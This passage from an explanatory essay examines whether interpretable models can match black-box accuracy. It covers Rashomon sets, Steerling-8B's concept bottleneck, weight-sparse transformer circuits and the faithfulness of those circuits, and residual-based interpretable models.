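Even when a proof shows that a simple model exists, finding it can be hard. Even the "large" Rashomon ratios in the 38 datasets were only about 10<sup>−37</sup>%, or one good tree in 10<sup>39</sup>, so nobody could find one by guessing. Finding the best sparse tree or rule list is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Rudin replies that failing to find an accurate interpretable model is weak evidence that none exists. Breiman's 1984 decision-tree algorithm, for example, may have missed better trees. Current algorithms find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can sometimes list every good one.

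The extra computation is still a drawback, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". In their benchmark, methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. This hardly matters for a model that a bank trains once a year, but it matters more to someone who has to retrain often or compare hundreds of settings.

Building an interpretable model can take expert labour, which may cost more than computing time. For Chen and Lin's credit model, someone had to group the features meaningfully and decide which curves should only rise or only fall. Where expert time is already scarce, such work could cause delays. Doboszewski and Elder describe a backlog of this kind in black hole imaging, where astronomers published images in 2024 and 2025 from data they had collected in 2018 and 2021. Machine learning is attractive there because it could speed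 up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder don't compare the labour that opaque and interpretable methods require.

Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid suggests that building an interpretable model can be worth the effort. Her team used logistic regression to predict manhole fires and explosions. Engineers could read the model, and their comments helped the team correct faults in the data and refine the problem. This benefit depends on having experts who can spot such faults and data that can be corrected.

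### When none may exist

A Rashomon set contains models that are nearly as accurate as the best one in a chosen class, but a model outside that class may be more accurate. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test and a new model makes 20 errors instead of 30. None of the original 16 models is then within 5 points of the best. Similarly, a simple model may be as accurate as any tree of depth 7 but much less accurate than a better kind of black box.

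In the TabArena ranking, the best pretrained networks now clearly beat tuned boosted trees. This casts doubt on Rudin's strongest claim, that complex neural networks have made no impact on many noisy problems "because they can't". The ranking mixes noisy and less noisy tables, so it doesn't refute her claim about the noisiest ones. But it shows that near-ties among older algorithms can't establish that no better model is possible.

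A simple model may also fail to be interpretable. According to Barbiero and colleagues, it is feasible to check that a user can follow a model only if the model's input compresses into a few quantities that the user can name. If the only quantities that preserve the information about the outcome mean nothing to the user, the designer must give up either accuracy or interpretability.

Rudin concedes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a very accurate classifier is possible, and good models have less room to differ. In a yes-or-no task, two models that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two that are each wrong 30% of the time can disagree on up to 60%. The Rashomon argument therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model for low-noise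 tasks, but one may still exist. For example, if one column of a table separates the classes perfectly, a single rule is enough.

Noise does not guarantee that a simple model will predict as well as a complex one either. Rudin counts language among the low-noise problems, which fits tasks such as identifying an article's topic. But predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because many words can follow the same sentence. Large neural networks still do it far better than simple models, because each word's probability depends on the preceding text in complicated ways.

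## Can language models be built to be interpretable?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Neither separable trees nor prototype networks can be applied directly to this task. A table column means the same thing in every row, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. In a film review, "good" is praise, "not good" is criticism and "not only good" is praise. An additive model with one contribution per word would have to give "good" the same contribution in all three phrases. Pair tables could handle "not good", but the third phrase needs a term for three words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words already has about 1.25 billion pairs.

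Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue more generally that linear models, decision trees and additive models assume each input already matches a concept the user understands. This assumption fails by default for text and images. Unlike a pixel, a word has meaning, but the meaning that matters for a prediction often belongs to a phrase or a whole passage.

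### Where does a text prototype begin and end?

A text classifier can copy ProtoPNet's scoring sheet. Suppose a network judges restaurant reviews by comparing them with stored examples, and it receives "The pizza was good, but we waited an hour":

| Prototype | Class | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tasty food, painfully slow service" | Negative | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| "Great pizza, we'll be back" | Positive | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

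The network predicts "negative", and most readers would find the match sensible. But they couldn't tell whether the score of 0.8 came from the slow service, the mention of food or the contrast between the two.

It is also unclear how long a prototype should be. A beak occupies one region of a photograph, but an opinion may take up one word, a clause, or two words at opposite ends of a sentence. A prototype of the single word "slow" could match "slow-cooked lamb", and a prototype of a whole review could combine several opinions. In a transformer, attention mixes information from other words into each word's vector before any comparison, so showing only the matching word would leave out much of what the network compared. Generating text is harder still because each token in the vocabulary is a class. With 100,000 tokens and ten prototypes per class, the network would need a million prototypes.

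Prototypes may be more useful for defining a single concept. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models that handle both images and text on copies of a handwritten digit in deepening shades of red. The models often ranked the copies wrongly, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when two images swapped places. For one of these two, Moondream2, the researchers then used images of known redness as prototypes and matched each test image to the nearest one in the latent space. This gave a perfect ranking, so the model had encoded the shades correctly but its answers did not reflect them. Unlike sarcasm or formality, however, redness has an obvious correct order.

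### Predictions as a sum of concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each named concept in a set applies, then makes its prediction from those estimates. Early versions for text used short lists of concepts, such as sport and business for news articles. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's technical report, describes how the company built its list of concepts. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the resulting groups, and a smaller network labelled the training text with these concepts.

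Steerling-8B has a transformer backbone that turns the text into a vector h at each position. An ordinary language model would calculate the score of every possible token directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If the vector for "Risk and Danger" adds 4 to the score of the word "risk" at an activation of 1, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5.

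In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The three concepts that contribute most to part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094). A person can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is writing, without retraining it.

People can read the sum, but not the backbone that sets how active each concept is. Image prototype networks have the same limitation. Guide Labs say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

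The concepts are only partly readable too. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, and the remainder accounts for the other 12.4%. Named concepts alone therefore account for at most 87.6%. People have to work out the meaning of the roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some of them, including concepts for British spelling and broken Unicode characters.

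To test the concept list, Guide Labs showed nine annotators words typical of the passages with a given concept, covering 100 concepts in all. The annotators recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind test of 34 concepts, annotators rated how well names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but it doesn't show whether someone who reads the active concepts can predict what Steerling-8B will write.

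The number of concepts is another obstacle. Barbiero and colleagues examined how Steerling-8B's output responds to small changes in its internal state, leaving out the unnamed concepts. They needed about 500 named concepts to account for nearly all of this response. Restricting the model to its 16 most active concepts made it depend on only those, but its predictions got worse. Guide Labs' final training stage uses a looser limit of 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, which is still a long list to read for every token.

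### What do the concepts cost?

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later technical report compares it with six open models of similar size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The others ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, with a mean of 57.8%. They used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison can't separate any accuracy lost because of the concepts from the effect of less training.

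Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale. For models that write one token at a time, the lowest loss (average prediction error) at each budget fell with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

ordinary model: C<sup>−0.060</sup>  with concepts: C<sup>−0.070</sup>

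Guide Labs suspect that the steeper fall is partly an artefact, so it may overstate how much the disadvantage of concept models shrinks as models grow. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look faster.

These experiments used between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 3.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations per model. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about 760 times as many as the largest ordinary model in the comparison. Guide Labs used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), but comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data would be a more direct test. The results make it less likely that the penalty for interpretability grows quickly with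 scale, but they don't establish that it stays constant.

Steerling-8B is also small by current standards. The developers of the leading models keep their sizes secret, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 22 times as many.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to make the backbone itself readable. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 is left. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person has a better chance of following them.

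The models learn from Python code. To see how a model performs a particular task, the researchers search for the smallest set of components that can still do it when all the others are frozen at their average activations. The remaining components and the connections between them form a circuit.

One of their 20 tasks is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit works in two steps:

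1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. This raises the score of the matching mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also contribute to other tasks.

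A second circuit gives better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected a longer list to dilute the signal and cause errors, and it did, both in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

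Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. This comparison holds performance equal, so it doesn't measure how much capability a model loses by being sparse. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes a model less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

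Reading the circuits is slow as well. The researchers interpreted three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Is the circuit what the model does?

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained sparse models on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found several signs that the search for circuits can mislead.

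In one test, the correct answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a pattern that makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The equivalent real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed a circuit of about ten nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Every example in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method.

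Gao and colleagues froze unused components at their average values. The replication froze them at zero, which gave smaller circuits. Its author thinks using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but the one for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. The author blames the search method, not sparse training. A sparse model's weights can still be read, but a neat diagram of a few of them may not explain the model's behaviour.

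Researchers have since tried to interpret weights without choosing a task first. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tries to explain single weights across all the training data, using a language model to automate the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained this way, far more than in ordinary models. This approach avoids some of the problems of searching for circuits, but explaining each weight does not by itself explain how thousands of them work together.

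Gao and colleagues also have early results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with added layers that translate between their activations. This might help people understand existing models. But the sparse model would then explain the other model only approximately, and researchers would still need to check how closely the two agree.

### Is the trade-off only a matter of design?

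Barbiero and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their theory sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The prediction depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow.

The theory itself implies that a model limited to such concepts can lose accuracy. If Z is the input, C the concepts and Ŷ the prediction, then

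I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I measures how much information each contains about the correct answer, Y. Concepts come from the input, so they can't contain more information than it does. If they leave out something relevant, the prediction can't recover it.

Barbiero and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a second, unrestricted part, the residual:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

F is the readable function of the concepts and r is the residual. The two parts train separately, so the residual can't change what F learns, and anyone can switch it off to recover the readable model. The combination can represent any function because r can supply whatever F lacks. This would be true even if F were useless, so the mathematics shows only that an accurate model can contain a readable part, which may itself be inaccurate. With the residual on, the prediction no longer depends only on the concepts.

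Their experiments show how much the models depend on the residual. The researchers trained five small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
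|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.21 | Lowest |
| Concepts only | 4.92 | More than 10 times the ordinary model's |
| Concepts with unrestricted residual | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Small version of Steerling | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's |
| Concepts with separate residual (ICRM) | 6.02 | Lowest of the four concept models |

According to the abstract, the new models "match" ordinary ones, but according to the results section, residuals close only most of the gap. ICRM, the design that follows from the theory, also has 43% more parameters than the ordinary model. With its residual switched off, its perplexity rises to about the level of the concepts-only model, so most of its fluency comes from the residual, which nobody can interpret.

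Changing a concept affects ICRM's predictions about twice as much as it affects those of a model with an unrestricted residual, and the effect is the same whether ICRM's residual is on or off. Someone who wants to steer ICRM's writing can therefore rely on the concepts, even though they explain only part of what it writes.

Even the largest of these models is about 800 times smaller than Steerling-8B, and the stories use a far simpler vocabulary than ordinary text. The experiments involved no human readers. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the conditions are fixed, mathematics or measurement can show whether a model meets them. But they agree that only a human study can test whether people can predict what a model will do on new inputs.
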